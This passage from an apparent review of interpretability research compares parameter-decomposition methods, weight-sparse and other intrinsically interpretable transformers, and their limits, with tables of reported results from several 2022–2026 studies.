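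Keeping only the needed pieces made the model clearly worse. The last column gives the share of training compute the original model had used when it reached the same loss as the reduced model.

| Version of the model | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded pieces partly removed at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Unneeded pieces removed completely | 2.94 | 12% |

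An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about a fifth. When the researchers trained each method in its usual way, VPD still balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders did, for all three ways of counting active parts. This advantage disappeared when they trained all the methods on the same objective, although VPD's results depended less on the choice of objective.

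The model didn't fully pass the strict test either. The researchers measured how far its predictions moved from the original using the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful removals and 40 after 320 steps, so removing certain combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces ruins the output. Bushnaq and colleagues think much more resistance to such removals is possible, though they don't aim for perfect resistance because an adversary can exploit tiny effects that never matter in practice. It isn't clear that the current level of resistance is enough to combine explanations of single inputs into an explanation of the whole model.

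To test how easy the pieces were to interpret, the researchers gave a language model several passages in which a piece was needed and one in which it wasn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. VPD's pieces scored about as well as standard transcoder features, but only when the researchers ignored cases of very low importance.

The adversary also changed the researchers' conclusions about individual predictions. Given "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. The researchers first found 14 pieces that gave the right answer on their own, but with the adversary they found a much larger set. Removing that set's output pieces in the second attention layer from the full model cut the probability to 0.015. Yet when the researchers ran the set alone without those pieces, it still predicted ">" with near certainty. The circuits for "Mary" and "John" could be misleading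 in the same way.

### Functions spread over several attention heads

Transcoders leave attention unexplained, but VPD can decompose it because attention also uses weight matrices. An attention layer computes a *query* and a *key* for each token, and each token attends to earlier tokens whose keys match its query. Each head has its own section of the query and key matrices, but a rank-one piece can span several heads' sections.

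In the model's second layer, one head puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and researchers would normally call it the previous-token head. VPD, which splits the model's weights into pieces, instead found one query piece and one key piece that work together across several heads and match most strongly when the tokens are close together. When the researchers removed this query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece made no noticeable difference.

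The same query piece also matches a key piece that responds to punctuation and line breaks, which helps the model look back to where a phrase began. So one head contributes to both functions, and each function is spread over several heads. A third function, which detects phrases such as "there is" and "it seems", was mostly in two heads.

In a circuit search that treats each head as one part, removing the previous-token head would damage several functions at once and leave each of them partly working elsewhere. The model could then look entangled even though its functions can be separated in another way, just as the tanh networks looked entangled when divided into neurons. However, the evidence comes from one layer of one small model, and the two pieces for recent tokens are needed on almost every token.

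### Editing one piece by hand

If a piece of a model's weights does one job, changing it should change only one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues found six pieces in an MLP layer that are active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They edited the output of one piece so that the model would continue with "o", turning every face into a surprised one. Making the model write "o" after every colon would have been too broad, because it also uses colons in ordinary text.

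The hand edit worked, but LoRA, which trains a small correction to a weight matrix, changed the emoticons with fewer side effects when trained on 947 examples. With 10 examples, LoRA had fewer side effects than the edit on nearby text but more on text in general. The researchers chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few pieces used only for them. The edit therefore shows that researchers can sometimes predict the effect of changing a piece, but not that most behaviours are this separable.

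### Decomposing only one ability

VPD takes a lot of compute. In July 2026, Vigouroux and Sharkey described a version that takes less, in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*. It explains what the model does only on chosen inputs, and puts everything those inputs don't need into one large remainder, which is left unexplained. Training still includes ordinary text, because otherwise the pieces could take any form that works on the chosen inputs and damage the model's behavior on all others.

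In the toy network with 100 functions, they asked for three and got exactly those, in about a fifth of the training steps. They then extracted the parts of Bushnaq and colleagues' language model that process CSS, the code that styles web pages. This took about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition and produced 1,638 pieces. A model made only of these pieces predicted CSS much as the original did, but failed on English and on other programming languages.

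Removing the ability was harder than isolating it, because many of the 1,638 pieces are also used for other kinds of text, so the researchers couldn't delete them all. They could remove individual pieces used almost only for CSS, including one for CSS indentation that wasn't active on Python indentation. This damaged the model's predictions for CSS but left its predictions for other languages unchanged.

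The cleanest separation was in a 12-layer model with 85 million non-embedding parameters, for two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". Among 248 pieces, some were needed only for "np", some only for "pd" and some for both. Removing the pieces specific to one line or the other erased the completions, with almost no effect on other text. When the researchers swapped what two pairs of pieces write, the model completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np". The researchers tried no other pairs, and training hadn't prepared the pieces for such a swap, so the result is strong evidence that the pieces do what the researchers think. But the lines are short and memorised word for word, which makes them much easier to isolate than knowledge of a subject.

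Other results raise doubts about what counts as a piece. On these two lines, the targeted method found 77 pieces in the four-layer model, whereas the full decomposition used 1,708. The targeted method can merge pieces that are always active together on the chosen inputs, so the number of pieces depends partly on which texts the researcher chooses. Vigouroux and Sharkey also note that when researchers repeated the full decomposition from a different random start, the average similarity between matching pieces was only about 0.5. Some of this variation is harmless. For example, the two-dimensional copying layer can be split into two pieces in infinitely many equally correct ways. But the variation also means that a single piece may have no meaning without the others it works with.

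The methods may also miss backup mechanisms. Vigouroux and Sharkey trained a toy network to copy a number in two separate attention layers, either of which could do it alone. The decomposition missed many of the pieces because one working copy is enough to reproduce the output. They found preliminary signs of the same problem in the CSS decomposition. If someone were trying to erase dangerous knowledge, an overlooked backup could leave it in place.

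### Models with billions of parameters

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, September 2026) applied VPD to larger models and compared it with the paper's own method, ASPD. ASPD links each piece of the weights to a feature learned from the model's activations, and that feature determines when the piece is active. It trains the pieces to reproduce the output of the weight matrix being studied, whereas VPD relies mainly on the model's final output. Cao and colleagues regard transcoders as a special case of this approach and tested them too.

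They decomposed one weight matrix in each of three open-weight models. For the interpretability test, they again had a language model pick the odd one out of five examples, so guessing would score 0.20. For the editing test, they removed the pieces that most affected a chosen feature and measured how well the change was confined to that feature, relative to removing random pieces. A score of 1 means no better than random.

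| Test and method | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability: ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| Interpretability: transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability: VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| Editing: ASPD | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Editing: transcoder | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| Editing: VPD | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

By these measures, VPD's pieces were close to meaningless on the two larger models. Training VPD to also match the matrix's own output raised its interpretability slightly, to 0.25 on Gemma and 0.24 on Qwen, but its edits were still about as poor as random ones. A likely reason for VPD's poor results is that one matrix in the middle of a deep model has only a small effect on the final output, which gives VPD little to learn from.

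The comparison is less favourable to ASPD than it looks in the table. Its developers ran the tests, and they used SAE features to judge the edits, which probably suits a method built on similar features. More importantly, ASPD drops two of the four requirements. Its pieces don't have to add up to the original weights, and nothing ensures the unneeded ones can be removed in any combination. Cao and colleagues tried adding these requirements and found mixed or negative effects. Without them, ASPD could have the same weakness as a transcoder, reproducing a matrix's output with pieces the matrix doesn't contain. The editing test partly addresses this worry, because the researchers subtracted the pieces from the model's real weights. Even so, the best edits were far from precise. On Qwen3-8B, the change in the chosen feature was only about 5% as large as the change in the others.

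GPT-2 small was the only whole model they decomposed, and they split 72 of its matrices into 442,368 pieces. They then looked for the known circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John. They found pieces for several of its steps, such as detecting a repeated name, and removing one pair from the weights suppressed the attention pattern they expected it to control. Some pieces were broader than the known step, for example responding to the word after any name instead of only the word after "John".

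### Does the method need a modular network?

Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that VPD assumes modularity. They assume that a network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and write: "Without modularity, networks simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units." This combines sparse use with separable functions, but a network can use few of its parts at a time and still have no part that belongs to a single function.

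Suppose a network has three pieces, P, Q and R. Task A needs P and Q, task B needs Q and R, and task C needs P and R.

| Piece removed | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | Fails | Works | Fails |
| Q | Fails | Fails | Works |
| R | Works | Fails | Fails |

On every input, one piece is unneeded and can be removed safely, so the decomposition meets the strict test. But removing pieces never disables task A alone. A researcher who tested only A and B would miss the damage to C and find a double dissociation, since removing P impairs A and spares B, while removing R does the reverse.

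VPD therefore requires a weaker kind of modularity than an auditor does. It can work on a model whose functions share parts, as long as different inputs use different combinations of those parts. The CSS results fit this description, since many pieces needed for CSS are also needed elsewhere. The pieces for "np" and "pd" and those used only for emoticons are closer to real modules, but researchers chose both examples partly because they expected them to be easy.

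When VPD does badly, it is hard to tell whether the model or the method is responsible. The four-layer model's output breaks down under a strong adversary, which may be because its functions are entangled or because training hasn't yet found the right pieces. Better training could help distinguish these explanations. If it produced a decomposition that withstood the adversary better and still needed only about 200 pieces per token, the method was probably at fault. If the new decomposition needed thousands, the model is probably more entangled than the current results suggest.

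## Can language models be trained to have the structure the methods need?

All the methods so far analyze a model as it is, but researchers can also train a model so that its neurons or weights are easier to separate into groups. Sparsity penalties did this in small MLPs, with some loss of accuracy. For language models, another problem is that an explanation of a specially trained model doesn't necessarily apply to the ordinary models people use.

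### A different activation function

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed only the nonlinear function in the MLP layers. Their replacement, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

The softmax turns a layer's numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, with the largest numbers getting most of the total. Each number is then multiplied by its share. Suppose four neurons represent a feature with an arrow of length 4. If one neuron carries the whole feature, (4, 0, 0, 0) becomes about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), which is almost as long. If all four share it equally, (2, 2, 2, 2) becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has a length of only 1. Training therefore favors giving each important feature its own neuron.

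On its own, SoLU made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding a normalisation step, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size, removed this loss. But rescaling can also restore features that SoLU has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues came to believe that this allows superposition to return through small activations, where people are unlikely to notice it.

They then compared neurons from SoLU models and ordinary models without knowing which were which. A rater spent one or two minutes on each neuron and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons were interpretable, compared with about 35% of neurons in ordinary models. In a 16-layer model, the normalisation step alone gave about half of the improvement.

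In the largest model, which had 64 layers and about 50 billion parameters, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. Raters saw 60 neurons from each model, so this is a difference of roughly five neurons, which could easily be due to chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise. They also later became more pessimistic about the test because it considers only strong activations. SoLU acts on the strength of activations, so it could make the strong ones look interpretable by pushing other features into the weak ones.

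### Allowing only a few neurons to fire

A stricter approach sets a hard limit on the number of active neurons. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on simple children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute on any token. A language model wrote a description of each of 100 neurons and used it to predict when the neuron would fire. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was 61% for neurons from an ordinary model with the same loss and 67% for neurons from an ordinary model with equally wide layers.

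Bricken and colleagues had found that neurons could still mix unrelated things even when only one neuron was active at a time. Width may explain the difference, because in a layer with more neurons, fewer unrelated things have to share one. Width isn't enough without the limit on activity, as the 67% result shows. The test also favours strong activations, as the SoLU test does.

This model can also be used as a more realistic test of other methods, since its active neurons and their output vectors are known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and an SAE on one layer. They gave both methods the correct dictionary size and sparsity, which nobody could know for an ordinary model. Neither method recovered the vectors exactly. The average cosine similarity between a neuron's true output vector and its closest match was 0.71 for the transcoder and 0.47 for the SAE.

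They also trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one. About 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80% of the activity associated with each new neuron, and one new neuron combined four unrelated functions. Compressing a sparse layer can therefore produce polysemantic neurons, but ordinary training may not produce them in the same way, because an ordinary model has no sparse layer to imitate.

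### Setting most weights to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the connections instead. They trained transformers at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also limited activations, but less strictly, keeping about a quarter of them.

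With so few connections, each neuron can read from and write to only a few axes of the residual stream, which Gao and colleagues call channels. The sparsity also makes these channels meaningful units, unlike the axes of an ordinary residual stream, because rotating them would make most of the zero weights nonzero.

To find circuits, they wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they trained an on-off mask over neurons, attention channels, and reads from and writes to the residual stream. The training keeps as few of these on as possible while reaching a target loss on the task, usually 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer. They fixed the parts that the mask turns off at their average activity.

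Circuits in a sparse model had about one sixteenth as many connections as circuits with the same task loss in an ordinary model with similar overall loss. Removing a circuit severely damaged performance on its task. A double dissociation would also require performance on other tasks to remain intact, which small circuits don't guarantee. Gao and colleagues report that concepts are often still spread over several nodes that also do other jobs, especially in complex tasks, though much less than in ordinary models. Wu and colleagues found that circuits for different tasks overlapped more as weights became sparser.

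### How the model closes a string

The simplest circuit handles quotation marks. A Python string that opens with a double quote must close with one, and likewise for single quotes. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and works in two steps:

1. The first MLP layer computes two numbers for each token. One is positive on any opening quote. The other is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one.
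2. An attention head in a later layer uses the first number to decide where to look and copies the second to the end of the text, where it favours the matching closing quote.

Suppose the opening quote gets an attention score of 5 and nine other tokens get 0. The head then gives the quote 94% of its attention (e⁵/(e⁵ + 9)). If the second number is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the head passes on +0.94 or −0.94, and the sign determines the answer.

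The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses nine of them. Only some of the nodes have the same meaning throughout the training data.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the result over all the tokens so far, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Because the average falls as the list gets longer (two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but 0.05 among 40), Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would close long nested lists incorrectly. It did, even with no parts removed. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

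The explanation predicted an error that the researchers had not used to find it, which is stronger evidence than a small circuit that reproduces known answers. But Gao and colleagues fully interpreted only three circuits, which they chose for their apparent simplicity, and each took about a day to interpret.

### Can pruning invent a circuit?

Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on short stories and mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. But the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsensical task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. That circuit needed about 30 nodes for over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 for the real task of choosing "he" or "she".

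A second test used prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the correct next word is "him", for Leo. If the two names always have different genders, a circuit can choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by taking the opposite of the second name's gender. These rules give different answers when both people are men. The full model chose correctly on 81% of such prompts, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Yet pruning often produced circuits that followed the second rule and almost always failed on these prompts.

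Drori sees this as a flaw in the pruning method, not necessarily in sparse training. The flaw may also be worse in this version, which set removed parts to zero instead of to their average activity. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but with around 100 nodes for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits fail a stricter test, in which researchers replace supposedly irrelevant activity with values from other inputs.

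The sixteenfold difference therefore needs checking with a better pruning method. A commenter on Drori's post recommends removing random or adversarially chosen sets of parts, as VPD does. The bracket circuit is better supported because a prediction based on it held in the unpruned model.

### Explaining single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied single weights instead of circuits. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short Python functions to describe those places. For the best function, restoring the weight only where the function applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else could recover at most 25%. The function also could not apply to more than half of all tokens,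 which ruled out descriptions that were too broad.

One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters on the words "import" and "from". Removing it raised the loss by 0.00042, and restoring it on those two words reversed essentially all of the increase. Describing individual weights this way can also show how a neuron's function is split among its inputs. For example, one neuron responds to numbers, and several of its nine input weights handle numbers with different digit counts.

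Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim then tested the descriptions on new text.

| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 35% | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 17% | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary model | 9% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 5% | 0.4% |

In the sparse models, up to 20% to 30% of the weights whose removal had a large effect received a confirmed explanation, compared with 0% to 3% in the ordinary models. Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data.

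However, the ordinary models had very few such weights, and the Pythia sample had none. An ordinary model spreads each function over many more weights, so a single weight may be the wrong unit to interpret, as a single neuron was in the rotated example. The result doesn't rule out the kind of interpretable pieces that parameter decomposition looks for.

The explanations also describe only *when* a weight matters, not what it computes. Nearly all of them depend on one token or its immediate neighbours, since short Python functions can't easily express meaning. This limitation probably makes the percentages too low. But Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's conclusion that the great majority of parameters have explanations depends on counting zero weights as explained. In a model with 99% zeros, that conclusion would be true even if nobody could explain any of the other weights.

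### Training a transformer that becomes a program

The *Discrete Transformer* imposes much more structure. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, designed it so that they could turn the trained network into a readable program. It differs from an ordinary transformer in three ways:

- The residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each layer adds new entries to the list and leaves the old ones alone, so variables don't overlap.
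- Each attention head copies one number from one position.
- Each MLP consists of tiny networks that usually read just two numbers and output one.

These choices start soft, so that gradient descent can adjust them, and become all-or-nothing during training. Zhang and colleagues then check whether each attention head copies from a fixed distance or finds the largest or smallest recent value. They use a search program to look for a formula that fits each tiny MLP's inputs and outputs. They then combine the pieces into Python code, working backwards from the answer.

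One task was to determine whether the last two bits of a sequence differ. A program can do this by copying the previous bit, *b*, and computing *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, where *a* is the current bit. The result is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match.

The method did about as well as an earlier one for recurrent networks on the tasks both could handle, and it also worked on tasks with continuous intermediate values. But these are all small algorithmic tasks, so the Discrete Transformer is still a toy network. Predicting text may require weighing thousands of features at once, which would be hard with modules that each take two numbers as input.

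### Bridges to an ordinary model

These explanations describe the specially trained model. They apply to a deployed model only if someone shows that the deployed model uses the same mechanisms, or deploys the specially trained model instead.

Gao and colleagues tried the first option. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with a *bridge* between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge is a pair of maps. One converts the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's, keeping only the largest values, and the other is a linear map that converts them back. Training also pushes the predictions of hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, towards those of the ordinary model.

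A researcher can then change one node in the sparse model, translate the change and apply it to the ordinary model. Gao and colleagues did this for two tasks with one four-layer ordinary model. In the first, they changed the node for quote type from double to single, and the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second, they changed a node that helps distinguish lines that need a colon, such as "while True", from lines that don't, such as "return True". This made a colon more likely, but the effect was weaker.

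The results suggest that the ordinary model has a direction for quote type that affects its answer, and that the sparse model's node at least roughly corresponds to it. They don't show that the ordinary model computes the quote type in the same way. The bridges match activations between layers, and one layer can produce the same output as another by a different method, as Olah's toy transcoder did. Each bridge also works like a sparse autoencoder, so it may have the same weaknesses. Subtracting the ordinary model's activations on one kind of prompt from its activations on the other might give an equally good steering direction without a sparse model.

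Training also covers only hybrids that switch models once. A four-layer model has eight attention and MLP layers, so there are 256 ways to choose which model supplies each one. A sparse layer could therefore fit well at the beginning or end of a run of sparse layers but fail between two ordinary layers.

The bracket mistake is in some ways better evidence of a shared mechanism, because the sparse circuit predicted a failure in models that nobody had trained to match it. But models with different mechanisms could also fail on long lists. A stronger test would use a bridge to locate the bracket average in an ordinary model, then check whether changing only that average corrects the mistake.

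### Deploying the special model instead

For weight-sparse models, the main obstacle to the second option is compute. Gao and colleagues estimate that these models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability, for both training and use. This is partly because graphics processors get most of their speed from circuits that multiply solid blocks of numbers, and models with scattered zeros can't use those circuits efficiently.

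Size is also a problem. Making a model wider without adding nonzero weights improved both its ability and its interpretability, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need for special pretraining a downside accepted for the sake of clean circuits. Gao doesn't present the work mainly as a way to make interpretable models. One proposal is to build bridges only for a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those involving deception, which would take less compute than covering everything a frontier model does.

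Modifying a pretrained model could take less compute than training a new one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes extra training that makes a pretrained model's attention sparse while preserving its original loss. If a company deployed the modified version, the explanations would describe the model in use. But the method has mainly simplified attention, so the MLP layers keep whatever entanglement they had.

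The largest models have the fewest constraints on their internal structure.

| Model | What training constrains | Scale | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Competition between neurons | About 50 billion parameters | Little loss of ability, but possibly hidden features |
| Steerling-8B | A layer of concepts before the output | 8.4 billion parameters | Benchmark scores about 10% below similar models |
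| Weight-sparse transformers | Which connections exist | Up to tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Discrete Transformer | Every variable and operation | Small algorithmic tasks | Doesn't model language |

The 50-billion-parameter version of SoLU appears to be the largest language model trained specifically to be easier to interpret, but Elhage and colleagues built it as an experiment. The closest to a deployed system is Steerling-8B, which the company Guide Labs released in February 2026. *Introducing Clarity* (Plant and Guo, 2026) describes a platform that runs on a version of Steerling-8B and has been available by invitation as a research preview since June.

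Steerling-8B sends its predictions through a layer of more than 33,000 labelled concepts, plus a channel for information that the labels don't cover. Each part adds a known amount to the score of every possible token, so a user can see how much a concept contributed and strengthen or weaken it. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) compared models across a thousandfold range of training compute. The loss in performance from adding concepts didn't grow with scale, and larger models predicted the concepts more accurately and relied on them more. The comparison models in the table used about 2 to 16 times as much compute as Steerling-8B, so the 10% gap probably overstates how much the concept layer reduces performance.

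These results are encouraging for a model of this size, though they come from the company that sells it. An outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), tested Steerling-8B and an ordinary model and concluded that mechanistic methods couldn't correct language models' errors, even though the models' internal representations were near-perfect.

The concept layer also explains only the last step. It accounts for about 4% of the parameters. A transformer determines which concepts to activate, and its internal steps have no comparable constraint. If Steerling-8B activates a concept for the wrong reason, an auditor can see the concept and suppress it, but finding the reason still requires the methods researchers use on any other large model.
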